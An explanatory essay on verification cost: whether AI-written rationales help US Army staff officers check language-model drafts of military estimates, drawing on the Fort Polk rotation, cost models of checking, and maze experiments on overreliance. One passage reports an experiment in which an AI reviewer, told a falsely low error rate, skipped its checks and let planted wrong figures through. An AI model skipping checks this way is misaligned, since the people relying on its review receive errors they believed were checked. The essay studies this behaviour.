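# Verification cost and whether AI explanations help staff officers check military estimates

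## Staff estimates and how language models came to draft them

A staff estimate is an assessment of one part of a military problem, such as supply, terrain or the enemy, that a commander uses to choose a plan. Until recently, people wrote these assessments entirely themselves. Some US Army staffs now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to write first drafts of their planning work, and an officer then has to decide how thoroughly to check each draft. The verification cost of a claim is the time, effort and access to information needed to find out whether it is right. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but experiments suggest that these reasons make a draft easier to check only under fairly narrow conditions.

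### What a staff does and what an estimate contains

The commander of a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, cannot personally know how much fuel the trucks hold, which bridges will bear them and where the enemy has put its artillery. A staff of officers and sergeants finds this out and advises the commander, who makes the decisions. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) traces modern staffs back to the experts who advised earlier commanders. In a brigade staff today, the S1 section handles personnel, the S2 intelligence, the S3 operations and the S4 supply.

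Each staff section keeps what the Army calls a running estimate, which it is supposed to update throughout the operation. The estimate is meant to tell the commander whether the current operation is going as intended and whether the force can support the next one. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper on large-scale combat operations by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, takes its list of an estimate's contents from the Army's planning manual: facts, assumptions, the status of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with the risk attached to each.

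That list sorts an estimate by subject, but someone checking an estimate will find it more useful to sort its statements into facts, assumptions, calculations, judgments and conclusions. Suppose a brigade wants to drive 100 trucks for 12 hours. It has 100 working trucks, a fact that a count or a maintenance report will confirm. Planners assume that the main road will stay open, treating this as true because they cannot yet know. If the Army's published rate for that truck is 10 gallons an hour, they calculate that the move needs 12,000 gallons. They judge that the fuel tankers can refill halfway without drawing enemy fire, though two competent officers might disagree about this. They then conclude that the supply section can support the plan, or that it cannot.

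Commanders mostly hear the conclusion. Villanueva and colleagues think they should, but complain that staffs too often brief raw quantities and leave the commander to work out what they mean. In their example, if the facts are two, four and three, and the conclusion is their sum, nine, the staff should brief the nine. But they add that staff members must be able to "show their work" when asked, so that others can verify it.

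That condition is fairly easy to meet when people wrote the estimate, because the officer who briefs the total of nine usually did the addition or sits near the person who did. An officer who briefs from a language model's draft may never have seen the two, the four or the three that add up to that total.

### Where estimates enter the planning process

An Army unit uses a seven-step method, the military decision-making process, to turn an order from a higher headquarters into its own order. Estimates inform nearly all of this process.

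1. Receipt of mission. The higher headquarters' order arrives, the sections bring their estimates up to date, and the staff sends subordinate units a warning order, an early notice of what is coming.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires. Most of the facts and assumptions in an estimate date from this step.
3. Course of action development. The staff devises several different plans.
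4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming. The staff plays each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, and each section notes the shortages and risks that turn up in its own field.
5. Course of action comparison. The sections rank the plans against a common set of criteria.
6. Course of action approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes out the chosen plan in full and hands it to the units that will carry it out.

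The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which publishes handbooks on staff work, warns that errors made early in the process become more of a problem as planning continues. In the invented case above, a wrong fuel rate in step 2 could rule out a sound plan in step 5, or let an unsound one reach the printed order, where readers would no longer see the rate.

### How widely the US military uses generative AI

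The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, in December 2025. Google's Gemini came first, and the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had only about 80,000 AI users when the portal opened (DefenseScoop, June 2026). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by late September, and he put the number who use it nearly every day at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

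The official figures are hard to reconcile. One day after Harper's report, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a one-week figure larger than Mazol's total for the portal's whole life. Mazol's total may have been old, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number at the start of July. In June, Michael had said that a million and a half people were using AI every day, three times Mazol's later count of daily users. By either September figure, more than half the department has at least tried the portal. None of the officials said how many of those people use it to draft estimates.

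Much of the use is clerical, and GenAI.mil began on a network for unclassified material, which keeps much real operational planning off it. Mazol said that the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks. Some units have begun using AI for core staff work. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's chief logistics officer, Colonel Crystal Hines, describes using it for first drafts of operation orders and estimates that this saves about five days of preparation. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division built its own tools to combine data on personnel and equipment, its officials told DefenseScoop.

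### The Fort Polk rotation

A much fuller account comes from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026 it took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades fight a resident opposing force, nicknamed Geronimo, in one of the most realistic exercises the Army runs. Three captains on the brigade staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the experience in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, also described it to reporters in June, in an interview that Wright published as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026).

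In the captains' most striking example, the lead plans officer put on a headset twelve hours into planning and talked through a complex defense for twenty minutes, covering terrain, routes, objectives, and contingencies. The intelligence and fire support officers broke in with details. A tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript of the officers' tactical plan into a first draft of a brigade operations order in the Army's standard format.

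The staff used AI in four other ways. When the division's order arrived, a tool pulled out the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour, according to the captains, or in under half an hour, according to Bell. A second tool drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer had a working product at the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Once the staff had settled its plan, AI drafted the timelines and coordination tables, which have to be updated whenever the plan changes. The executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

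Bell added that each staff section had built its own bot and trained it on Army doctrine and the brigade's procedures. Over ten days, the intelligence section's bot took in more than 25,000 spot reports, which are short messages about what drones and soldiers have seen. That is about a hundred an hour, day and night, so probably no one could have compared the bot's output with more than a sample of the reports.

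Neither the captains nor Bell let AI devise courses of action. Bell's reason was a limit of the technology. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) opens with his remark that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." The captains' main reason was that they regard devising the plan as work for the commander and staff, because it calls for tactical imagination and a sense of the risk the commander will accept. A better model would therefore remove Bell's objection but not most of theirs.

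By the end the staff had produced three complete brigade operations orders in roughly 23 hours each, fast enough to leave subordinate units the two-thirds of the planning time that Army practice reserves for them. The captains say this is much faster than most brigades manage under the same pressure. Bell said the order for the defense was ready 72 hours ahead, whereas brigades at Fort Polk normally publish theirs at about the time Geronimo's scouts set out. Bell also said the staff could spend a little over four hours on wargaming. Neither account includes a comparison brigade working without AI, so the size of the gain can be judged only against the officers' experience of what is usual.

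### The errors, and what the account leaves open

The drafts also contained mistakes. The captains list four kinds:

- incorrect unit designations, so that a task could go to the wrong unit
- inverted phase lines, which are named lines on the map that commanders use to control how far and when units move
- invented names for control measures, the general term for such lines, boundaries and points, which sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order
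- time-distance calculations, meaning how long a unit needs to get somewhere, that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

They write that any one of these errors in a published order could have led to soldiers firing on their own side, a missed linkup between units or a breakdown in timing at a critical moment. They call this danger "hidden confidence" because the wrong passages were as polished as the right ones, and nothing in the text showed which were which. The section chiefs, the officers in charge of each staff section, caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as validated.

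This testimony is useful because it comes from people who did the work, but it is the only evidence available. The captains are describing a method that they helped introduce and that they recommend to other brigades. They do not report how many mistakes the section chiefs found, in how many pages, or how many of the 23 hours the search took. They call AI extraction of tasks from the division's order less error-prone than reading by eye, but give no error count for either method. Even a full list of the errors reviewers caught would leave out the ones they missed. The captains credit the result to training and discipline and rule out luck. They may be right, but a single rotation with no independent audit of the finished orders is not enough to tell. They also acknowledge that their tools ran on an unclassified network with a working connection, which a staff at war may not have.

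### Redoing, checking and accepting

March times illustrate a choice that the section chiefs at Fort Polk faced repeatedly. Suppose a draft order allows a column two hours to reach a linkup, but the march actually takes three.

The officer can redo the work by measuring the route, choosing a realistic speed for the road and the hour, and calculating the time. The answer will be as good as the officer's skill allows, but the draft will have saved no work on that line, and a staff that redid every line would be back to planning without AI.

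Checking means testing the draft's figure and keeping it if it passes. The officer might see that the draft assumed 60 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour, know that trucks on that road at night average 20, and correct the time from two hours to three. Some errors are far quicker to check for than the work is to redo. For example, an officer can search the text of the division's order and find in seconds that a control measure was invented. But properly checking a march time given without a route or speed takes almost as much work as calculating it again.

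The officer can instead accept the figure and pass it on. This takes no extra work at that moment and is the best choice when the draft is right, but an error can leave one unit waiting an hour at the linkup for another that is still on the road.

Most officers would redo any line of an order that worries them, check some others and accept the rest. How they divide their effort depends on how much work each option takes and on what they expect to find. Researchers have since put this trade-off into a formal model.

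A rationale, the reasons a language model writes to support its answer, could change that division. If the draft reads "two hours, because the route is 60 kilometers and the column averages 30 kilometers an hour," the officer has two numbers to look up and can quickly spot a wrong one. If it reads "two hours, given favorable terrain and light traffic," the officer has nothing new to look up, but the figure sounds more considered, and an officer already inclined to accept it may feel better about doing so. The Fort Polk accounts don't show when a rationale leads an officer to catch an error that would otherwise have gone through and when it only makes acceptance more comfortable, because neither the captains nor Bell mentions whether their tools gave reasons. The evidence on this comes from laboratory experiments, and almost none of the participants were staff officers.

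## When checking is worth its cost

An officer who doubts a march time in a draft can spend a minute checking it or an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. The calculation adds the minutes spent on the check to the minutes other people later lose to errors the check missed. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

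### How long to check

Lijo's model uses four numbers. A draft is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong, the checker takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find the error and R minutes to repair it. If the checker misses the error, somebody later loses c minutes, such as the hour one unit spends waiting for another at a linkup. The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the checker never raises a false alarm.

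It also assumes that the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). That is 63% after κ minutes, 86% after twice as long and 95% after three times as long, so each minute adds less than the one before. This rule comes from search theory, which began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War (*On the true detection probability*, 2023). AI code reviewers show similar diminishing returns. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), more effort caught more faulty changes with every AI model, but for Anthropic's Opus most of the gain came from raising effort from low to medium.

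Checking for V minutes then has an expected total cost, in minutes, of

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

The first term grows by a minute for every minute of checking, while the last term shrinks. The first minute of checking cuts the expected harm by about q(c − R)/κ minutes. If that is less than one, the first minute costs more than it saves and every later minute is a worse bargain still, so the officer should not check at all. The break-even point is an error rate of

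q† = κ/(c − R)

If drafts are wrong more often than this, the officer should keep checking until another minute would save only a minute, which happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

Stopping there leaves errors in a share q† of all drafts. If the share of drafts that are wrong, q, is below q†, nobody checks, so the escaped-error rate is q. The escaped-error rate is therefore the smaller of q and q†.

In an invented example, one supply estimate in ten contains an error, repairing an error takes 15 minutes, and a missed error takes the people who have to deal with it a total of 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

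| Average time to find an error (κ) | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 23 minutes | 1% | 34 minutes |
| 36 minutes | about 36 minutes | 4% | 74 minutes |
| 60 minutes | about 30 minutes | 6% | 91 minutes |
| 100 minutes | none | 10% | 100 minutes |

Checking time rises at first because a harder search takes longer, but each minute of a harder search also prevents less harm. With κ at 10, the first minute of checking saves almost ten minutes of expected harm. With κ at 60, it saves a little over a minute and a half, so the officer is soon better off stopping. With κ at 100, it saves slightly less than the minute it takes. An officer who accepts a draft after a glance may be lazy, or may have judged correctly that looking harder wasn't worth the time.

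The third row also shows that a slow check can help only a little, since half an hour of checking reduces the expected loss from 100 minutes to 91. An officer who could write the same estimate correctly by hand in an hour would do better to do that. But checking is often much quicker than redoing the work. On one benchmark of professional work, experts reviewed a draft in a little over a quarter of the time the task took.

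If a better AI reduces the share of drafts with errors from 10% to 2%, and κ is 10, the officer should check each draft for about 7 minutes instead of 23. But 1% of drafts still go out wrong, because the shorter check offsets the AI's improvement. To send out fewer errors, a staff has to make checking easier or treat errors as more serious. A rationale that gives the officer something quick to look up reduces errors by lowering κ. One that only sounds convincing leaves κ unchanged and lowers the officer's estimate of q.

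### Believing the wrong error rate

That second effect can cause large losses. Suppose the officer in the example, with κ at 10, believes that 2% of drafts are wrong when the truth is 10%. The officer checks for 7 minutes, which is 16 minutes less than with the correct belief, and about 5% of drafts go through with errors instead of 1%. Counting the later harm, the net loss is 24 minutes per draft. Believing that half of all drafts are wrong leads to a net loss of only about 8 minutes. Lijo advises erring on the side of paranoia.

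To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the example's 1% threshold, a staff would have to audit nearly 300 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three orders in its whole rotation, far too few for such an audit.

Lijo tested how a false error rate affects AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a brief giving nine financial figures for three companies, taken from filings newer than the AI models' training data. Some drafts of the brief contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

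When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was not gradual, as the formula says it should be. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none. Lijo then ran a set of drafts, 30% of which were wrong, and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate of 30%, it had never skipped the check, and no wrong figures had got through. By the time values in the instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes a draft and caused 135 minutes of harm.

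The false rate made the AI reviewer look up lines less often, but whenever it looked up one that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo writes that the experiment "says nothing directly about people." It tested one AI model, which followed costs stated in its instructions. Experiments with mazes suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. But a section chief isn't given an error rate for a draft, accurate or not. The chief has to judge how reliable the draft is, partly from how it reads, which is why the Fort Polk captains worried about wrong passages that were as polished as the right ones.

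### Trust, verify or ignore

Lijo's officer already has a draft and means to use it. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) considers readers of scientific papers, who, unlike the officer, can also ignore what they are given. A reader who ignores a paper gains and loses nothing. Trusting it brings a benefit if it is right and does damage if it is wrong. Verifying it takes some effort, but the reader then uses it only if it is right.

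A reader can ignore an estimate, trust it, or verify it. The reader should ignore it if its chance of being right is below the ratio of the time needed to verify it to the value of a correct estimate. The reader should trust it if that chance is at least one minus the ratio of verification time to the damage from a wrong estimate. Between these thresholds, the reader should verify it. Suppose a correct estimate is worth 500 minutes to a staff, a wrong one does 1,000 minutes of damage, and a full check takes 100 minutes. The staff should ignore estimates that are less than 20% likely to be right, trust those that are at least 90% likely to be right, and verify the rest.

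As checking takes longer, the middle band shrinks from both ends. It closes when checking takes value × damage ÷ (value + damage), which is 333 minutes here. Beyond that, checking is never the best choice, and the staff do best to trust any draft that is more than two-thirds likely to be right and ignore the others.

Kuhle's main argument is that readers move toward that point as writing gets easier. AI multiplies the number of papers but readers have no more attention to give, so checking one paper leaves less time for the others. As the effort of writing falls toward zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies, and readers go by the author's reputation instead. A staff section that drafts ten products where it used to draft two has the same problem, unless AI reduces the effort of checking even faster than the effort of writing.

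Longer drafts take more checking. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer must check, without finding an error, to trust a draft. If half of all drafts contain two false claims, a reviewer who finds no errors must have checked 5 claims in a 10-claim draft, or 40 in an 80-claim draft, to be 80% sure the draft is sound.

### Small differences in ability, large differences in behavior

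A staff can rarely ignore a draft in Kuhle's sense, because the commander still needs an estimate. The alternative is to write the estimate by hand. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. A worker can do a task by hand, accept an AI's result without checking it, or check the AI's result. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and the model assumes no bias, laziness or mistaken belief about the AI.

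In this model, if handing over a little of the task is worthwhile, handing over all of it is better still. The worker therefore hands over everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can decide which. In an illustrative example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Skill at checking and efficiency at doing the work both run from 0 to 1. For workers with an efficiency of 0.8, the model's formulas place the switch between a checking skill of 0.35 and one of 0.36. The worker at 0.35 does everything by hand, while the worker at 0.36 gives everything to the AI, catches about a third of its errors, and succeeds slightly over 74% of the time. The better checker produces slightly worse work because they are just good enough at checking to find delegation attractive.

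Weak checkers can do much more damage. Suppose two workers each have a checking skill of only 0.1. One has an efficiency of 0.73, works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. The other has an efficiency of 0.71 and finds manual work slightly more tiring. This worker accepts whatever the AI produces and succeeds 65% of the time. On the example's scales, the second worker gains 0.05 units by delegating while the institution loses about 2.2, because success matters more to the institution and the worker's effort matters little to it. A better AI can lower a worker's success rate. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker at 0.73 also stops working by hand and succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%.

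Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the switches easy to see. They also fit the model to records from one clinician reading chest X-rays, but they present this as an illustration, not a test. When they add a penalty for relying heavily on AI, the switches become gradual, but the institution is still harmed. The argument therefore shows that sensible people can delegate in ways that hurt their employer, but not how often they do.

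### Can minutes stand for lives?

All this arithmetic invites an obvious objection. A wrong estimate can get soldiers killed, and no number of minutes is equivalent to a life.

Even an officer who refuses to put a number on how bad a missed error would be implies one by stopping the check. Lijo's formula can be used to work out that number from the stopping time. With q at 10% and κ at 10, an officer who stops after half an hour is acting as if a missed error were as bad as losing about 2,000 minutes, and one who stops after an hour as if it were as bad as losing about 40,000. The only way to avoid implying a number is never to stop, but that can also kill people, because battalions that receive an order late have less time to scout and rehearse.

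The objection that high stakes call for more checking is correct. If the loss from a missed error is 100,000 minutes instead of 1,000, the best checking time rises from 23 minutes to 69 when κ is 10, and from zero to nearly eight hours when κ is 100. Eight hours is about a third of the time the Fort Polk brigade took to write an entire order, and a deadline would usually end such a check long before further checking stopped being worthwhile.

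Lijo also offers a way to decide without first putting a figure on the harm an error does, which is to calculate how harmful an error must be before the AI stops being worth using. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error does less harm than losing 600 minutes. A commander may have no idea how many lost minutes a failed linkup is equivalent to, but still be sure that it is worse than losing ten hours.

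### The person checking rarely pays for the error

Lijo notes that a missed error often harms someone other than the checker. In the example with κ at 10, the force loses 1,000 minutes to a missed error and would want a 23-minute check. Suppose the officer who signs the draft expects to lose only 100 minutes, through an awkward conversation and some rework. Checking is then worth the officer's time only if more than 12% of drafts are wrong, so the officer does none, and errors escape ten times as often as they would with the 23-minute check.

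*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study, describes Army officers who routinely certified that they had met requirements when they had not had time to. An earlier War College count had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Since reporting failure was seldom an option, officers chose which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done. The study relied on discussions with scores of officers, so it cannot show how common the practice was, and it covered training and administration, years before staffs had language models. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a signature on an AI draft proves that anyone checked it.

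Rewarding officers for accurate products may not close the gap. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, because someone who checks nothing is still right nearly every time. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. They propose planting errors and rewarding the people who catch them, so that the incentive depends on how often the organization plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking also helps in their model. Captains don't earn a bonus for each error they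 catch, so these results apply to them only by analogy, with evaluations and reprimands in place of pay. A staff that planted errors would also need a reliable way to remove them before an order went out.

Officers have motives that these models leave out. Many know the soldiers who will drive the route, and the section chiefs at Fort Polk did check. But caring about the outcome may not be enough to make officers check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. In the first of its studies, the researchers asked 314 people hard questions about movies, a task very different from staff work.

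### Errors that no search will find

Lijo's detection rule implies that a checker who keeps going will eventually find any error. Some searches are easier because they have a definite end, as when an officer compares the control measures in a draft with those in the division's order. Lijo's AI reviewers also had a finite search, since nine lookups covered every figure, and they missed no errors when they made all nine.

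Other errors can't be detected from anything the officer can consult. If a draft puts the enemy's reserve in the wrong town and no report mentions the reserve, rereading the draft will not reveal the mistake. A small change to the formula covers this case. If only 70% of errors are findable, with q at 10% and κ at 10, the best checking time falls from 23 minutes to 19, because part of the search is for errors that can't be found, and about 4% of drafts go out wrong instead of 1%. Errors that no amount of checking would catch account for three of those four percentage points. Lijo's surprising result is also weaker in this case. An AI that made errors in only 2% of drafts would reduce the share that go out wrong to about 1.6%, since it would make fewer unfindable errors.

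A checker can also look at an error and miss it. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, analyzed searches in which looking in the right box can fail, with a chance of failure that varies from one look to the next. Lijo's rule allows for missed looks but assumes that each new look is equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful when the same officer rereads the same page with the same assumption in mind. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 errors planted in research papers, several AI reviewers together caught far more errors than a single reviewer did. This suggests that a reviewer misses some errors because of blind spots, which more time would not fix.

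An explanation could help staff officers find errors they would otherwise miss, as well as errors that are slow to find. If a march time comes with its route and assumed speed, an officer may be able to find in two minutes an error that was impossible to find without them.

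## The maze experiments and the verifiability argument

Researchers on explainable AI had hoped that explanations would help people see when an answer is wrong, but their experiments mostly disappointed them. People who saw an explanation often became more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance, and they usually measure it as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept.

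Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran one of the larger experiments, with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, so when the AI picked the wrong option, these participants read a competent argument for it.

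The AI's help was useful. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, while the AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

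Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and gave nutritional reasons for the replacements it suggested. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its suggestion and reasons straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, against 49% for people with no AI. Prompting people to think first, for example by making them answer before they saw the suggestion, raised accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the wrong suggestions.

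### Five studies with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that explanations had failed because they saved people little work. Most people can tell quickly whether a review is positive, and following an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering it. Accepting the AI's answer takes no thought. This is the same trade-off as in Lijo's model, with mental effort in place of minutes. The team predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

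Mazes let the researchers vary both kinds of effort. In five studies, 731 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real way out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

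The table gives the main comparisons. A positive number means less overreliance. The researchers called a difference notable if its 95% credible interval excluded zero. Under their statistical model, the true value has a 95% chance of falling within that interval.

| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route rather than no explanation | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
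| Highlighted route rather than no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route rather than no explanation | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route rather than written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route rather than written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents a maze rather than 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

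The paper gives no unit for these estimates, but they are probably log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They can't be percentage points, because another interval in the paper runs up to 154. If they are log-odds, the highlighted route in hard mazes cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of nearly six, which would reduce a 50% chance of accepting it to about 15%.

The first study, with 340 people, compared showing highlighted routes with giving no explanation. Highlights notably reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where they also made people's answers more accurate. In easy mazes they made no notable difference, as the team had predicted. But people overrelied much less in easy mazes to begin with, so there may have been little overreliance to reduce.

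The second study provides the best evidence for the theory. It added 170 people who saw the AI's route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up," beside the maze. These describe the route step by step, as a highlight does, but the reader has to trace each step across the grid. People with written directions overrelied more than people with highlights, and no less than people with no explanation. The difference between written directions and highlights probably comes from the effort of checking the route.

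In the third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes in hard mazes even more obvious. For 16 people, the highlight stopped where the route hit a wall. For 15 others, it turned blue beyond the wall, and none of those 15 accepted a wrong answer. Each of them would have seen only three wrong suggestions, so that result rests on about 45 decisions. Even if all 45 were independent, people could have accepted wrong answers at a true rate of 6% and still produced the same result. A staff would also find this kind of explanation hard to copy, because a program that can color the illegal step has already found the error and could reject the answer itself.

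The fourth study offered 114 people bonuses for correct answers in hard mazes. They overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, and highlights again reduced overreliance.

In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation too, for fewer credits. The smaller payment rose or fell after each choice to find the amount at which the person valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. The explanations people valued most were generally the ones that had reduced overreliance.

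### How much cheaper, and what the walls gave away

In the medium mazes, tracing a highlighted route was less work than solving the 25-by-25 maze, and people gave up credits to have the highlighting, but it didn't notably reduce overreliance. This suggests that checking has to take much less effort than doing the task, and that a rationale that shortens a 20-minute check to 15 minutes might make no difference.

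However, the evidence for such a threshold is thin. The interval for medium mazes runs from a slight increase in overreliance to a large reduction, and much of it overlaps with the interval for hard mazes. A benefit that grows steadily with task difficulty would fit the data about as well. The team's earlier workshop paper, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), treats the medium result as unproven in its text, but according to one chart caption, explanations reduced overreliance in medium mazes too.

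The walls may be an even greater limit on what a staff can learn from the maze experiments. The AI's answer was always wrong if its route crossed a wall and right otherwise, so participants didn't need to know how the AI had chosen its exit or how reliable it was. Ordinary prose seldom contains such a clear sign of error. The march time justified by "favorable terrain and light traffic" would read the same whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues used what they call "perfect" explanations so that poor ones would not confuse the results, and they acknowledge that real AI systems don't produce them.

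Before the maze experiments, the same team ran two experiments with text, which an appendix describes. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. The researchers stopped both experiments early because they saw no large effect, and did not report the figures. They think the task was too easy, since people can skim five paragraphs for key words. In the harder version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 participants in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. The task may well have been too easy, but a supply estimate looks more like five paragraphs of text than a maze.

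### Explanations as certificates

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld both worked on the experiment with reviews and logic questions. In their 2023 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, they argue more generally that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They think this matters more for a single decision than whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

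They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check. Suppose someone wants to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Finding a coloring can take an enormous amount of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a highlighted route makes the solution to a maze quick to check. The comparison is loose, because a computer can solve a maze quickly, but a person takes much longer to find a route than to trace one.

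To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In five cases the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 cases it did not, and none showed complementary performance. The other three showed complementary performance, but they also did so without the explanation.

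The split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. The maze study is one of the five successes, so the table is not independent support for it. The successes also all involve puzzles or questions with a definite answer, such as trivia. Many of the failures involve predictions that nobody could have verified at the time, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. The table therefore can't show whether better explanations would have helped with those tasks. Fok and Weld doubt that they would, because they argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself.

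The format of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it allows verification. In one of their examples, an AI states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, which is enough to verify the answer. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence of praise, but this doesn't verify the answer because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A staff officer could meet both cases in one draft. A quoted line from the division's order can prove that the division set a particular deadline, but a quoted report of enemy trucks moving north does not prove that the enemy will attack there.

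### One-sided checks and the shortest route

Even a maze allows only what Fok and Weld call one-sided verification. A legal route to an exit proves that the exit is reachable, but an illegal route does not prove that it is unreachable, since the AI may have missed a legal one. In the experiments, a route through a wall always meant a wrong exit, but only because the researchers had designed them that way.

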